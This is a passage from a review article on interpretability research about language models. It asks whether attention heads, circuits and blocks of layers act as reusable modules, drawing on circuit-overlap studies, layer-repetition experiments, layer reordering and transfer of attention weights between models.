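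The brain's language network handles word meanings as well as syntax. In both studies, hypernymy is the only task about word meaning. Hanna and colleagues found that it groups with the formal tasks when measured by cross-task faithfulness, but with the functional tasks when measured by circuit overlap.

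## Whether different tasks reuse the same circuits

Hanna and colleagues chose formal tasks that all concern grammar, word forms or word meanings, so some resemblance between the tasks' circuits is unsurprising. Reuse is more informative when tasks differ in wording and subject matter and share only the operation they need. The induction circuit performs the same operation across many different texts, but it has just two heads. Larger circuits have several stages, and two tasks could share only some of them.

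### Names and colours

In 2023, Merullo and colleagues compared two such tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. The first is indirect object identification, the task with two names and a gift. In the second, which is about coloured objects, a prompt might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. Each of these prompts begins with a solved example to show that the answer should be a colour.

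The researchers traced both circuits with path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the change in a head's output reaches only one destination, such as the final prediction or the queries of a later head. They first found the heads that affect the prediction directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on back through the model.

| Stage | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice | Mostly the same heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice |
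| 2 | Inhibition heads steer attention away from "Robert" | Content-gatherer heads steer attention towards "blue" |
| 3 | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Mostly the same mover heads copy "blue" |

In the names task, a "negative mover" head also lowers the probability of "Robert". The two circuits share 25 heads. Another four are only in the names circuit and three only in the colours circuit, so the overlap is 25/32, or 78%. Two random sets of this size would share about two heads. The figure counts only attention heads, so MLP blocks that serve every task cannot have inflated it.

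The researchers also traced two other tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes a year. Its circuit has 18 components, of which only three belong to the names circuit and four to the colours circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital uses four of the same mover heads to copy out the answer but relies on MLP blocks for most of the earlier computation. One would expect this pattern if the mover heads have a specific function that some tasks need more than others.

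A further experiment tested whether the shared parts also work together in the same way. GPT-2 Medium always answered the colours task with one of the three colours in the question, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours, which did not help the mover heads choose. When the researchers forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes.

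The gain in accuracy is less impressive because the researchers had to supply the information about which colours were wrong. The negative mover head demotes whatever it attends to, so correcting it alone was bound to help, and it raised accuracy to 78.1%. Correcting only the inhibition heads was more informative, because it raised accuracy to 81.5% even though these heads have little direct effect on the prediction. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours and contributed roughly three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the names circuit. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works for colours as well as names, even though the model does not use it properly for colours.

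Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may identify the object in question too late for the inhibition heads to use that information. The content-gatherer heads are mainly in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. If this is right, the colours task would need inhibition heads in later layers, because each head runs in only one layer.

Larger models also seem to reuse individual heads less. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the XL heads that mattered most for names still behaved as mover heads on colours, but other heads mattered more for colours. A larger model may have many heads that can copy, and may use different ones for different tasks, in which case comparing only the most important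 heads would miss the shared function.

### Combining circuits for string operations

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) studied tasks whose relationships are known exactly. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten operations that edit a string of symbols. Given A B C, for example, "copy" returns A B C, "echo" returns A B C C, "repeat" returns A B C A B C, and "reverse" returns C B A. Other operations swap the first and last symbols, move the first symbol to the end, join two strings or delete one of them.

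To find a circuit, the researchers learned a mask over the coordinates of every block's output, whereas Csordás and colleagues had learned one over the weights. They replaced each dropped coordinate with its average value. In small transformers whose circuits they had built by hand, the method recovered every neuron correctly.

Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping the ends and moving the first symbol overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, yet these three did worse than many others on other tasks. The copy circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others. The circuits for echoing, repeating and swapping the ends could also copy, but the copy circuit could not do their tasks. This suggests that echoing, repeating and swapping the ends build on copying.

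The study also exposed a weakness of cross-task faithfulness. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swapping, on a scale where 1 means that the circuit's predictions match the full model's. But copying and swapping give the same output except at the two ends of the string. At the ends, the copy circuit scored 0.01 because it was still copying.

Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every coordinate that belonged to either one. The union of the repeat and reverse circuits could echo with 78% accuracy, though neither circuit can echo alone. The union of the swap and reverse circuits moved the first symbol to the end in 33% of cases. But the unions often lost abilities that the original circuits had, which should not happen if the parts were independent modules. The reverse circuit reversed strings with 96% accuracy, for example, but adding the swap circuit reduced this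 to 45%.

Some of the new abilities may come from the union's larger size. The full model can already echo, and a union restores more of the full model than either circuit does alone. The largest of the ten circuits, which kept 39% of the coordinates, also did well on all four tasks that involve two strings. The experiment is stronger evidence that circuits contain reusable parts than that they can be assembled like functions in a program. It also used one small model trained only on these operations and their combinations, and this training encouraged shared parts unusually strongly.

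### Whole components and single neurons

Overlap between related tasks is hard to interpret without knowing how much unrelated tasks overlap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) addresses this with six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks are two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and false", the names task, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of science questions.

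For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers scored every component with EAP-IG and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of its lists. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks, and once with individual MLP neurons. They then measured consistency, which is the share of an average example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. They also measured the specificity gap, which is how much more accuracy on a task drops when its own circuit is set to zero than when another task's circuit is. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 40 on average, the gap is 20 points.

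| Units | Method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components recur across examples, but removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to their tasks, but they leave out most of the neurons that matter on any one example. Mean ablation gave similar results.

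The gap for whole components is small because MLP blocks dominate these circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, it contains all 28 MLP blocks, and the other tasks' circuits contain more than half of them. Few abilities could survive removing so many blocks, whichever task's circuit they came from. The small gap therefore shows that these circuits are too coarse to isolate a task, but not that the models lack specialised heads.

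The researchers tried to deal with this by separating the components that two circuits share from those that only one of them has. This revealed task-specific components for only one of the six tasks, addition. Removing the components exclusive to the addition circuit reduced accuracy on addition by 95% and on the other tasks by 25%. For the other five circuits, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more.

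The low consistency of neuron circuits should also be interpreted with care. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% comes to about 24,000 neurons per example, of which an average of only 2,242 were included in a task's circuit. Removing these neurons still caused specific damage on most tasks. Many of the rest may be noise, or may respond to the particular numbers or words in an example. The exception was the names task, where removing the circuit did not affect accuracy. This is expected from the work of Merullo and colleagues, because the names circuit relies mainly on attention heads, which a circuit made only of MLP neurons cannot include.

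In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits but far less consistent than circuits made of whole components. Their average consistency was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and over 90% for whole components. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, close to the 29.7% for neurons, but they used about a tenth as many units.

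The names task shows why consistency across examples may be the wrong criterion for features. Removing the 256 features common to most examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top 10% for each example separately made the right name far less likely. The researchers conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name differ from example to example. This is compatible with a general mechanism, since the same heads could copy "Matthew" in one sentence and "Kelly" in another, passing on different features for each name.

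The overlap between circuits also depends on the method used to find them. Relevance patching (RelP) uses almost the same formula as edge attribution patching but changes how the gradient passes through attention, normalisation and nonlinear functions. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of whole components had an average overlap of 0.23, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method thus altered a circuit more than changing the task did, so overlaps from different studies are not directly comparable.

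### Modules and infrastructure

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. This is consistent with the work of Hanna and colleagues, who found a set of MLP blocks in every circuit they extracted. The other three were attention heads, which the researchers examined on 16 prompts per task. One head directs 76% of its attention to a marker at the start of the text. Such heads are called attention sinks, and they often contribute little on a given input. Another divides its attention between that marker and the rest of the prompt. The third directs 74% to the body of the prompt, much of it to whatever the task depends on, such as the digits in addition or the names in the names task.

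The researchers treat low specificity as a limitation of circuit discovery, but they also suggest that it may arise because training favours general operations, such as retrieving information from the text, that support many behaviours. These operations may help models handle new situations. On this view, the shared components deserve study in their own right.

Whether components shared across tasks count as reusable modules depends on why the tasks share them. An MLP block that puts every token's vector into a usable form would be general infrastructure, and removing it would disrupt nearly every task. A model needs a mover head only when the answer is somewhere in the text, so removing the head would affect only those tasks. Of the two, only the mover head resembles a convolutional filter, which has one describable function.

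The specificity gap cannot distinguish a shared circuit from general infrastructure. Suppose the names task and the multiple-choice tasks use the same copying heads, but addition does not. Removing these heads would damage all the copying tasks equally, so comparing one of them with another would give a gap of zero, just as removing infrastructure would. The difference would show up only on tasks that don't need copying, such as addition. A better test would be to decide in advance which tasks need a function, remove the part thought to perform it, and check whether those tasks fail while the others still work.

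Merullo and colleagues come closer to such a test because they included tasks with different requirements and changed the inhibition heads to see how the mover heads responded. But they did not remove the shared heads and measure the effect on unrelated abilities, so the names circuit has not been shown to be separable. The evidence that it is general is stronger, since the model uses the same heads for two quite different kinds of prompt.

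### Whether a shared head has the same role each time

Even a head that belongs to two circuits might do different things in them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked at this within the names task. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit for one prompt at a time by asking why each head attends where it does. Ignoring some details about position, a head scores a pair of tokens by

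xᵀΩy = Σ σ_k (x · u_k)(v_k · y),

where x is the current token's vector, y is the earlier token's vector, and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. The right-hand side splits the score into pairs of directions, u_k and v_k, each with a strength σ_k. A pair adds a lot to the score only if x points along u_k and y points along v_k. In one pair, for instance, u_k could mean "looking for the second name" and v_k "is the second name". The researchers call what an earlier component writes along one such direction a signal. They rank the signals by their effect on the head's attention and remove them one after another until the head no longer attends to the token.

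Researchers traced the circuits that two models used on prompts about giving a gift, with 15 wordings and two name orders. The recipient was named either first ("Justin and Daniel", where Daniel gives) or second ("Jack and Kelly", where Jack gives). In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean groups based on name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups based on wording.

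The same mover head copies the answer in both of GPT-2's groups, but it receives different signals. When Kelly is the recipient, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the mover head uses that signal to find the name. When Justin is the recipient, this signal cannot identify him because he comes first, so the mover head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A single diagram of "the names circuit" would merge these two ways of identifying the recipient. The descriptions of the signals are tentative, because a language model could use such descriptions to tell relevant text from random text for only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in the larger Gemma 2 2B.

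Results across languages were similar. Franco and colleagues translated the names task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. As in earlier work on English and Chinese, the model used many of the same components for each language. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names. Within each order they grouped by language, because some signals were specific to one language. Circuits differed more between more distantly related languages (correlation 0.88), but four languages provide only six pairs, so this is suggestive at best. Still, a list of shared heads would make the mechanism look more independent of language than it is.

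Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept the information in the prompt fixed and changed only the task. Each prompt states whether each of three arrows, A → B, B → C and A → C, is present. One instruction asks whether there is a path from A through B to C, and the other asks whether there is a direct arrow from A to C. In five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers nudged the output of one head in a fixed direction and measured how much later parts of the model responded.

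The pattern of influence between heads changed with the instruction in every model. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, for example, the effect of one head on a later one more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, when the question changed from the path to the direct arrow. The same head's effect on another head went from −0.0145 to almost zero.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers also changed the task without changing the prompt. They calculated the average difference in early activations between prompts that asked about the first arrow and prompts that asked about the second. When they added this difference to the activations for prompts about the first arrow, the models answered the question about the second. Applied in either direction, the edit switched the answer in all 512 cases where the two questions had different answers. Two random edits never changed an answer. Two heads that the researchers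 followed throughout also changed what they responded to. In Gemma, the second arrow's share of the total response rose by 79 percentage points in one head and 97 in the other.

The heads may still have been performing the same function. A head that passes on the fact needed to answer a question will pass on a different fact when the question changes. Most heads after the edited layer shifted in the same way, especially deep in the model, which suggests that many were receiving different information from earlier layers. Restoring either of the two heads to its original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, so neither head controlled the task on its own.

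In another experiment, the models, this time after extra training on such tasks, had to say whether two arrows were both present. Here the researchers did keep the change to one head's output constant, and it represented the first arrow being present. A later head responded 1.40 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.53 times as strongly in Qwen when the second arrow was also present and the first could therefore decide the answer. Mohapatra and Bassett correctly conclude that a component's role depends on the state of the network that receives its output. This dependence is compatible with a stable function, because a fixed rule that needs both of its inputs, such as max(0, a + b − 1), behaves in the same way. It does make a head harder to move to another model, which would also need later components that respond to the head in the right way.

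### Heads that represent the task

Some attention heads carry information about which task the model is performing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found them by converting each head's output into the words it would make more likely. When a prompt asks for the capital of Japan, some heads, which the researchers call lexical task heads, produce words such as "cities". Others, which they call retrieval heads, produce the answer, "Tokyo".

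One study tested 17 simple tasks, prompting the model for each task either with an instruction or with examples such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. Similar tasks also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. However, the criteria for counting a head are lenient, because only one of its top ten words has to match a prepared list, on only 10% of the prompts.

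Patching provided firmer evidence. The researchers recorded the heads' average outputs on prompts that stated the task and inserted them into prompts that contained only a query, such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the performance, depending on the task. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. The heads therefore output much the same information about a task whether the prompt uses instructions or examples. The wide range of results shows that these heads account for only part of how models represent tasks.

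The strength of the lexical task heads' output also helps explain why models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt. The output was stronger on prompts that the model answered correctly. Strengthening it on failed prompts corrected some of the answers and led more retrieval heads to produce the right word. If a list of products and their makers includes an ambiguous example, such as "Hwasong-6: North Korea", a model may name a product's country instead of its maker, and the heads for the maker task become less active.

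A part can have a stable function without a fixed output. For example, one head in layer 16 produces "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. It makes more sense to say that the head indicates the kind of answer required than to treat each output as a separate function, just as a mover head copies a name in one task and a colour in another. Yang and colleagues mostly strengthened such heads instead of removing them, so their experiments show more about what the heads can do than about what the model would lose without them.

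## Whether blocks of consecutive layers act as units

A block of several consecutive layers may also act as a module that performs one step of reasoning, which would make it a much larger module than a head or neuron. The main evidence for such blocks comes from an experiment that changes the order in which the layers run without changing any weights.

### Running layers twice

A model with ten layers normally runs them in the order

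1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10.

To repeat layers 4 to 6, the experimenter sends the output of layer 6 back to layer 4:

1 2 3 4 5 6 4 5 6 7 8 9 10.

This takes about 30% more computation but adds no weights. Layer 4 now also receives vectors from layer 6, the one connection that did not exist in training, and this could plausibly harm the model.

In mid-2024, David Noel Ng took the open model Qwen2-72B to first place on a public leaderboard by repeating a block of seven middle layers, as he recounts in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026). He had chosen the block using two small tests, one of hard arithmetic and one of predicting how strongly characters in a dialogue feel certain emotions. He did not use the leaderboard's benchmarks to choose it, so luck in the choice is unlikely to explain the result.

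Repeating a single layer almost never helped. Ng adds in a short summary, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), that blocks with too many layers made the model worse. He infers that training forms functional circuits in the stack of layers, and that these circuits work only when whole. They are far larger than the circuits other researchers trace, since seven layers of such a model contain hundreds of attention heads.

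### Shorter blocks and single layers

Later experiments found useful blocks of other sizes. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) cites a block of three layers, 12 to 14, in the 24-billion-parameter model Devstral. In the original replication, repeating this block raised accuracy on 50 logic puzzles from 22% to 76%. The gain of 27 correct answers is too large to be due to chance. But the puzzles have five options, so the unmodified model did little better than guessing, perhaps because it often failed to give its answer in the expected form. A later run again showed a large gain in mathematics, but small losses on other tests.

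Panuganti reports that the boundaries of such blocks are sharp. In Mistral-7B, repeating three layers near the start raised accuracy on a reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%. Extending the block to five layers put accuracy 5.9 points below that of the unmodified model. These figures are all multiples of 1/17, so the test probably had 17 questions. The gain would then be seven questions and the loss one. On a broader test with 250 questions, layer repetition lowered Mistral's accuracy by 5.6 points.

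*One Layer, +12%*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, tests the effect of repeating each of the 666 possible blocks of consecutive layers in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Repeating layer 21 alone raised the combined score on 16 arithmetic questions and 16 dialogues by 11.9%. Repeating the best block, which had 22 layers, raised it by 14.0%. That block included the model's last layers, although the post says repeating those layers produces nonsense.

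Ng then tested Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. He searched thousands of configurations with 16 questions of each kind, then re-tested 397 of them on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 dialogues. In this re-test, only four offered the best available trade-off between score and size:

| Layers repeated | Extra layers | Arithmetic | Dialogues | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | +0.018 | +0.095 | +0.112 |
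| 31–33 | 3 | +0.021 | +0.097 | +0.118 |
| 30–34 | 5 | +0.028 | +0.098 | +0.126 |
| 26–33 | 8 | +0.028 | +0.101 | +0.129 |

Repeating layer 33 alone produces 87% of the largest gain. Ng interprets this as evidence of a small core circuit around layers 30 to 34. But if the circuit worked only as a whole, repeating one of its five layers should have achieved very little.

Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found that repeating layers near the start of the model helped most. They repeated one attention layer at a time in four Pythia models with at most 1 billion parameters and tested them on ten reasoning tasks. A single repeat of a layer in the first tenth of the model raised scores by an average of 8.8% relative to the original score. Repeating middle layers gave mixed results, and repeating late layers tended to make the model worse. They also trained a small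 network to mix the outputs of the original and repeated layers. It gave nearly all the weight to the repeated layer for early layers, but much less for deeper ones.

In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, long repeats starting in the first few layers produced nonsense. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Eyal and colleagues compared the probabilities of given answers, so a model could score well even if it could no longer write sensible text. Panuganti's method, which predicts useful blocks from how much each layer changes the residual stream, places the first such block 21–25% of the way through Qwen models. The best single layers in the other two experiments, layer 33 of 64 and layer 21 of 36, are just past the middle. These locations differ so much that it is hard to identify the blocks with one standard part of the model.

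### Luck in choosing the best block

With small tests, a search will find large gains even if no block is useful. Suppose repeating a block changes the result on a share d of n questions, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. The measured effect then has a standard deviation of

√(d/n).

With d = 0.1 and n = 32, this is 5.6 percentage points. If 666 configurations were independent and had no real benefit, the best would still appear to gain about 17 points. Real blocks overlap, and the arithmetic and dialogue tests give partial credit, so the true figure should be lower. Even so, the gain from layer 21 in Qwen3-4B, equivalent to 6.3 points, is weak evidence by itself. Only 14 of the 35 single layers tested beat the unmodified model. Seven of the eight best were between layers 17 and 26, which is more persuasive because random gains would be more scattered.

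Ng's re-test shows how unreliable the small tests were. In his first search, no single repeated layer raised the dialogue score by more than 0.013, but layer 33 raised it by 0.095 in the re-test. The best block in the first search, layers 24 to 34, had gained 0.210 in total, whereas no configuration gained more than 0.129 in the re-test. The larger arithmetic test also had a different mix of questions, so luck may not explain the whole drop. The gain from layer 33 on 139 dialogues is probably real, but the test is narrow. The model rates emotions on a scale from 0 to 10, and it could score higher by using the scale differently without understanding the dialogue any better.

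Results also differ with model size. Panuganti found gains of 0.4 points (one question) to 10.0 points on his 250 questions in four models with up to 3 billion parameters, and losses in two models with about 7 billion. The unmodified 3B Qwen model scored 49.2%, below the 60.0% of the 1.5B version, so the test probably measures something besides reasoning, such as the form of the answer. He concludes that layer repetition suits small models, but Ng's gains came from models with 27 and 72 billion parameters.

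Selection is an even bigger problem when each question has its own order of layers. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) searches for such an order, skipping or repeating any layer. According to *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026), this search uses the correct answer and finds orders that solve many problems the model gets wrong with its normal order. But if ten altered orders each gave a random answer to a question with four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time. Altered orders are useful only if a system can choose among them without knowing the answer, and later researchers have trained separate networks to do this.

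### Refinement of a shared representation

The gains that survive larger tests could have a different cause. On this view, the middle layers all work on the same kind of representation and improve it a little at a time, so a second pass simply adds more improvement. The design of the residual stream makes this plausible. If a layer adds f(x) to its input x, running it twice gives

x + f(x) + f(x + f(x)).

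Repeating a layer helps if the layer moves the vector part of the way toward a target, and hurts if it adds a fixed amount. Suppose a coordinate of the vector should be 1 and starts at 0. A layer that halves the distance to the target brings it to 0.5 on the first pass and 0.75 on the second. A layer that always adds 1 brings it to 1 on the first pass and overshoots to 2 on the second.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, tested this idea. They first ran blocks of Gemma 2 2B three times each and tried every possible start and end. Every version did worse than the normal model on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. They suspected that repetition produced vectors unlike any the layers had received in training. They therefore averaged the vectors after each extra pass with the earlier ones:

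ĥ⁽ᵗ⁾ = (h⁽⁰⁾ + h⁽¹⁾ + … + h⁽ᵗ⁾) / (t + 1),

where h⁽⁰⁾ is the vector after the normal pass and h⁽ᵗ⁾ is the vector after t extra passes. The best block for this method was again in the middle, between 40% and 60% of the way through each model.

The gains were small. The largest came from a related way of blending, which raised the score on mathematical word problems from 25.0% to 26.4%, with a margin of error of 1.2 points. Llama 3 8B improved on some tests and got worse on others. Random noise of the same size usually did worse than blending, which suggests the extra pass contributes something useful, but most of these differences are also within the margin of error.

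Ng's similarity measurements also fit this view. He gave Qwen3.5-27B a factual sentence and a poetic one, each in English and Chinese, and compared the resulting vectors at every layer. Through most of the middle of the model, a sentence was more similar to its translation than to the other sentence in the same language. Ng argues that the middle layers can be repeated because their inputs and outputs share a common form. But the refinement explanation depends on the same assumption, so the measurements do not favour indivisible blocks over refinement, and four sentences are a very small sample.

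Training can make a model better suited to running some of its layers more than once. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), models that had gained layers during training improved consistently when their middle blocks ran again. *T²MLR* (2026) describes a model that feeds a middle-layer vector from one token into an earlier layer at the next token. Restricting this loop to a middle block, sometimes only 20% of the network, often worked better than looping through all the layers. These results support reusing a model's middle layers, but they do not show that ordinary training produces blocks that act as units, because the first models gained their layers in an unusual way and the second was trained with the loop.

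### Skipping, swapping and reordering layers

If the middle layers refine a shared representation, a model should tolerate losing one of them or running two in the wrong order. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely changed how well a model predicted text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted layers one at a time in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, and separately swapped each pair of neighbours. The altered models usually kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Changing the first layer did severe damage, and the last layers were also sensitive. In the middle, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, so layers still contributed when they ran in the wrong order.

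Lad and colleagues propose that a model processes text in four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combine word fragments and neighbouring words | Heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| 2 | Build features of meaning | Probes best distinguish senses of a word such as "bank" in the middle layers |
| 3 | Turn features into predictions | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
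| 4 | Remove unlikely predictions | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common |

The stages may explain why repeating middle layers is safer than repeating the first or last ones. A layer that joins word fragments is of little use on words that are already complete. But the stages merge gradually, and a model can lose a middle layer without losing the stage it belongs to, so the stages are not indivisible units of the kind Ng describes.

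The middle layers also differ from one another. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered larger parts of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and of BERT, an older language model. They skipped the middle layers, ran them in reverse or random order, ran them in parallel and averaged their outputs, or replaced all of them with copies of the centre layer. Running the layers in random or reverse order hurt performance less than skipping them. Replacing them with copies of the centre layer did by far the most damage, and performance quickly fell to chance.

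Skipping and copying both remove the other middle layers, so the extra damage from copying must come from running one layer repeatedly. This rules out the simplest form of the refinement view, in which every middle layer makes the same kind of improvement. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation but perform different operations on it. Repeating only the centre layer of Llama 2 three times, with the other layers in place, did not improve the model, so the gains from repeating single layers in the Qwen models do not occur in every model.

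Layer order mattered most for mathematical word problems and ARC's science questions, and less for common-sense tests such as choosing a plausible end to a sentence. When the middle layers ran in parallel, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except the math one. So some tasks seem to need steps in a fixed order, as a circuit does. Average performance on ordinary text can hide this dependence on order. For example, the induction circuit needs its previous-token head to run before its induction head, but a model that lost this circuit could still predict most words that do not repeat an earlier phrase.

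Newer studies also make it harder to divide a model into blocks of layers. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that the most important layers depend on the task, the model and how performance is measured. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* found that removing half of the attention layers from Llama 3 70B reduced performance by only 1.8%, while removing MLPs made performance collapse. Tests on whole layers cannot reveal this difference, because each layer contains both attention and an MLP.

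### Circuits side by side in the same layers

A third possibility is that a model contains circuits that work in a fixed order, but none of them takes up a whole block of layers. Each layer has many heads and thousands of neurons, so circuits that span different ranges of layers can share a layer. Suppose circuit X uses layers 20 to 22, Y uses 21 to 26, and Z uses 18 to 21. Repeating layers 20 to 22 runs all of X again, but only the beginning of Y and the end of Z. The measured effect is the gain from repeating X minus the loss from repeating only parts of Y and Z. Moving the block by one layer changes this balance, so even a sharp boundary does not show that the block contains exactly one circuit.

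There is also no strong reason for circuits to occupy neighbouring layers, because the residual stream lets distant layers work together. Panuganti speculates, however, that training moves related steps together because unrelated layers between them would interfere.

The colours task in GPT-2 Medium gives an example of side-by-side parts. If the inhibition heads run too early in this task, as Merullo and colleagues suspected, repeating layers 12 and 13 might improve performance, because these heads would run again after the object had been identified. The gain would come from putting two existing steps in a better order, not from gradual refinement or from the two layers acting as a unit.

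### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experimenter could choose a seven-layer block on one set of questions, then vary the second pass on a new set. The normal first pass would stay the same throughout. The explanations predict different results:

| Second pass | If the block works only whole | If the layers refine step by step |
|---|---|---|
| All seven layers in order | Full gain | Full gain |
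| Six of the seven layers | Little or no gain | Most of the gain |
| All seven in random order | Little or no gain | Much of the gain |
| One layer | Little or no gain | Some gain |
| A block shifted by one layer | Little or no gain | Nearly the full gain |

The test would need about 1,000 questions for each kind of task. If repetition changed 10% of the results, the standard deviation would then be one point, small enough to distinguish a full gain of five points from half that gain. Random noise as large as the second pass's effect would serve as a control.

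Circuits that lie side by side could produce either pattern, so detecting them requires a finer version of the experiment. The experimenter would first trace the circuits for several tasks, then let only one circuit's heads and MLP neurons add to the residual stream during the second pass. If this preserved the gain on that circuit's task and avoided the losses on others, the useful unit would be the circuit rather than the block.

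Ng tried the single-layer version in two models, with opposite results. In Qwen2-72B, single layers almost never helped, as expected if a block works only as a whole, but his tests were small. In Qwen3.5-27B, where the tests were larger, layer 33 alone gave most of the gain. The second result favours refinement, or a useful mechanism that fits within one layer, over a block that must run as a whole.

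## Moving trained parts into other models

Portability is the strictest of the four tests because a part can depend on the rest of its model in ways that nobody notices until someone moves it. A portable part has to keep its function among weights that were trained without it, whereas layers that a model runs twice still work with the weights they were trained with.

How hard it is to move a trained part depends on the receiving model. An untrained model can adapt to the new part as it learns. Two fine-tuned copies of the same model still store most information in the same directions, while two separately trained models may share little besides their design.

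### Copying only the attention or only the MLPs

In selective transfer, researchers train a model on simple generated data, copy one type of component into a second model whose other weights are random, and then train the whole second model on a new task. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* to find where a model stores what it learns from procedural data, meaning sequences that a short program generates by a rule. The rules included copying a list, removing repeated items, tracking a stack of items, and matching brackets.

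One of the new tasks tests recall. The model reads 30 marker-value pairs, then sees one marker again and must give its value. An induction circuit could solve this task. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs. A model that started from random weights reached 11.3%.

| Rule learned first | All weights copied | Attention only | MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
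| Removing repeats | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| Stack | 55.2% | 98.9% | 7.1% |
| Nested brackets, four types | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

For the copying rule, transferring only the attention weights raised accuracy from 18.8% to 99.0%. The attention heads had evidently learned something useful for recall, while the other weights had specialised so narrowly in the original task that they hindered the new model. For nested brackets, however, transferring attention alone was no better than a random start. The useful mechanism for brackets may need both attention and MLPs. The full copy may also have included learned vectors that mark each token's position, which attention-only transfer leaves out.

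Pretraining could also help simply by giving the weights a better overall size. To test this, Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Accuracy on recall fell from 98.9% to 17.2%. Adding random noise to the weights had little effect at a level of 0.01 but lowered accuracy to 50.8% at 0.05 and 32.9% at 0.10. Recall therefore depends on the precise arrangement of the weights. Sorting depends on it much less. Its accuracy was 98.7% with intact weights, 94.2% with shuffled weights and 82.7% from a random start.

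The researchers also built a model by combining the attention weights of a model that had learned to remove repeats with the MLPs of one that had learned a cellular automaton, a rule that repeatedly updates a row of zeros and ones.

| Starting weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Attention from the repeats model | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
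| MLPs from the automaton model | 8.7% | 63.1% | 70.5% | 77.1% |
| Both | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

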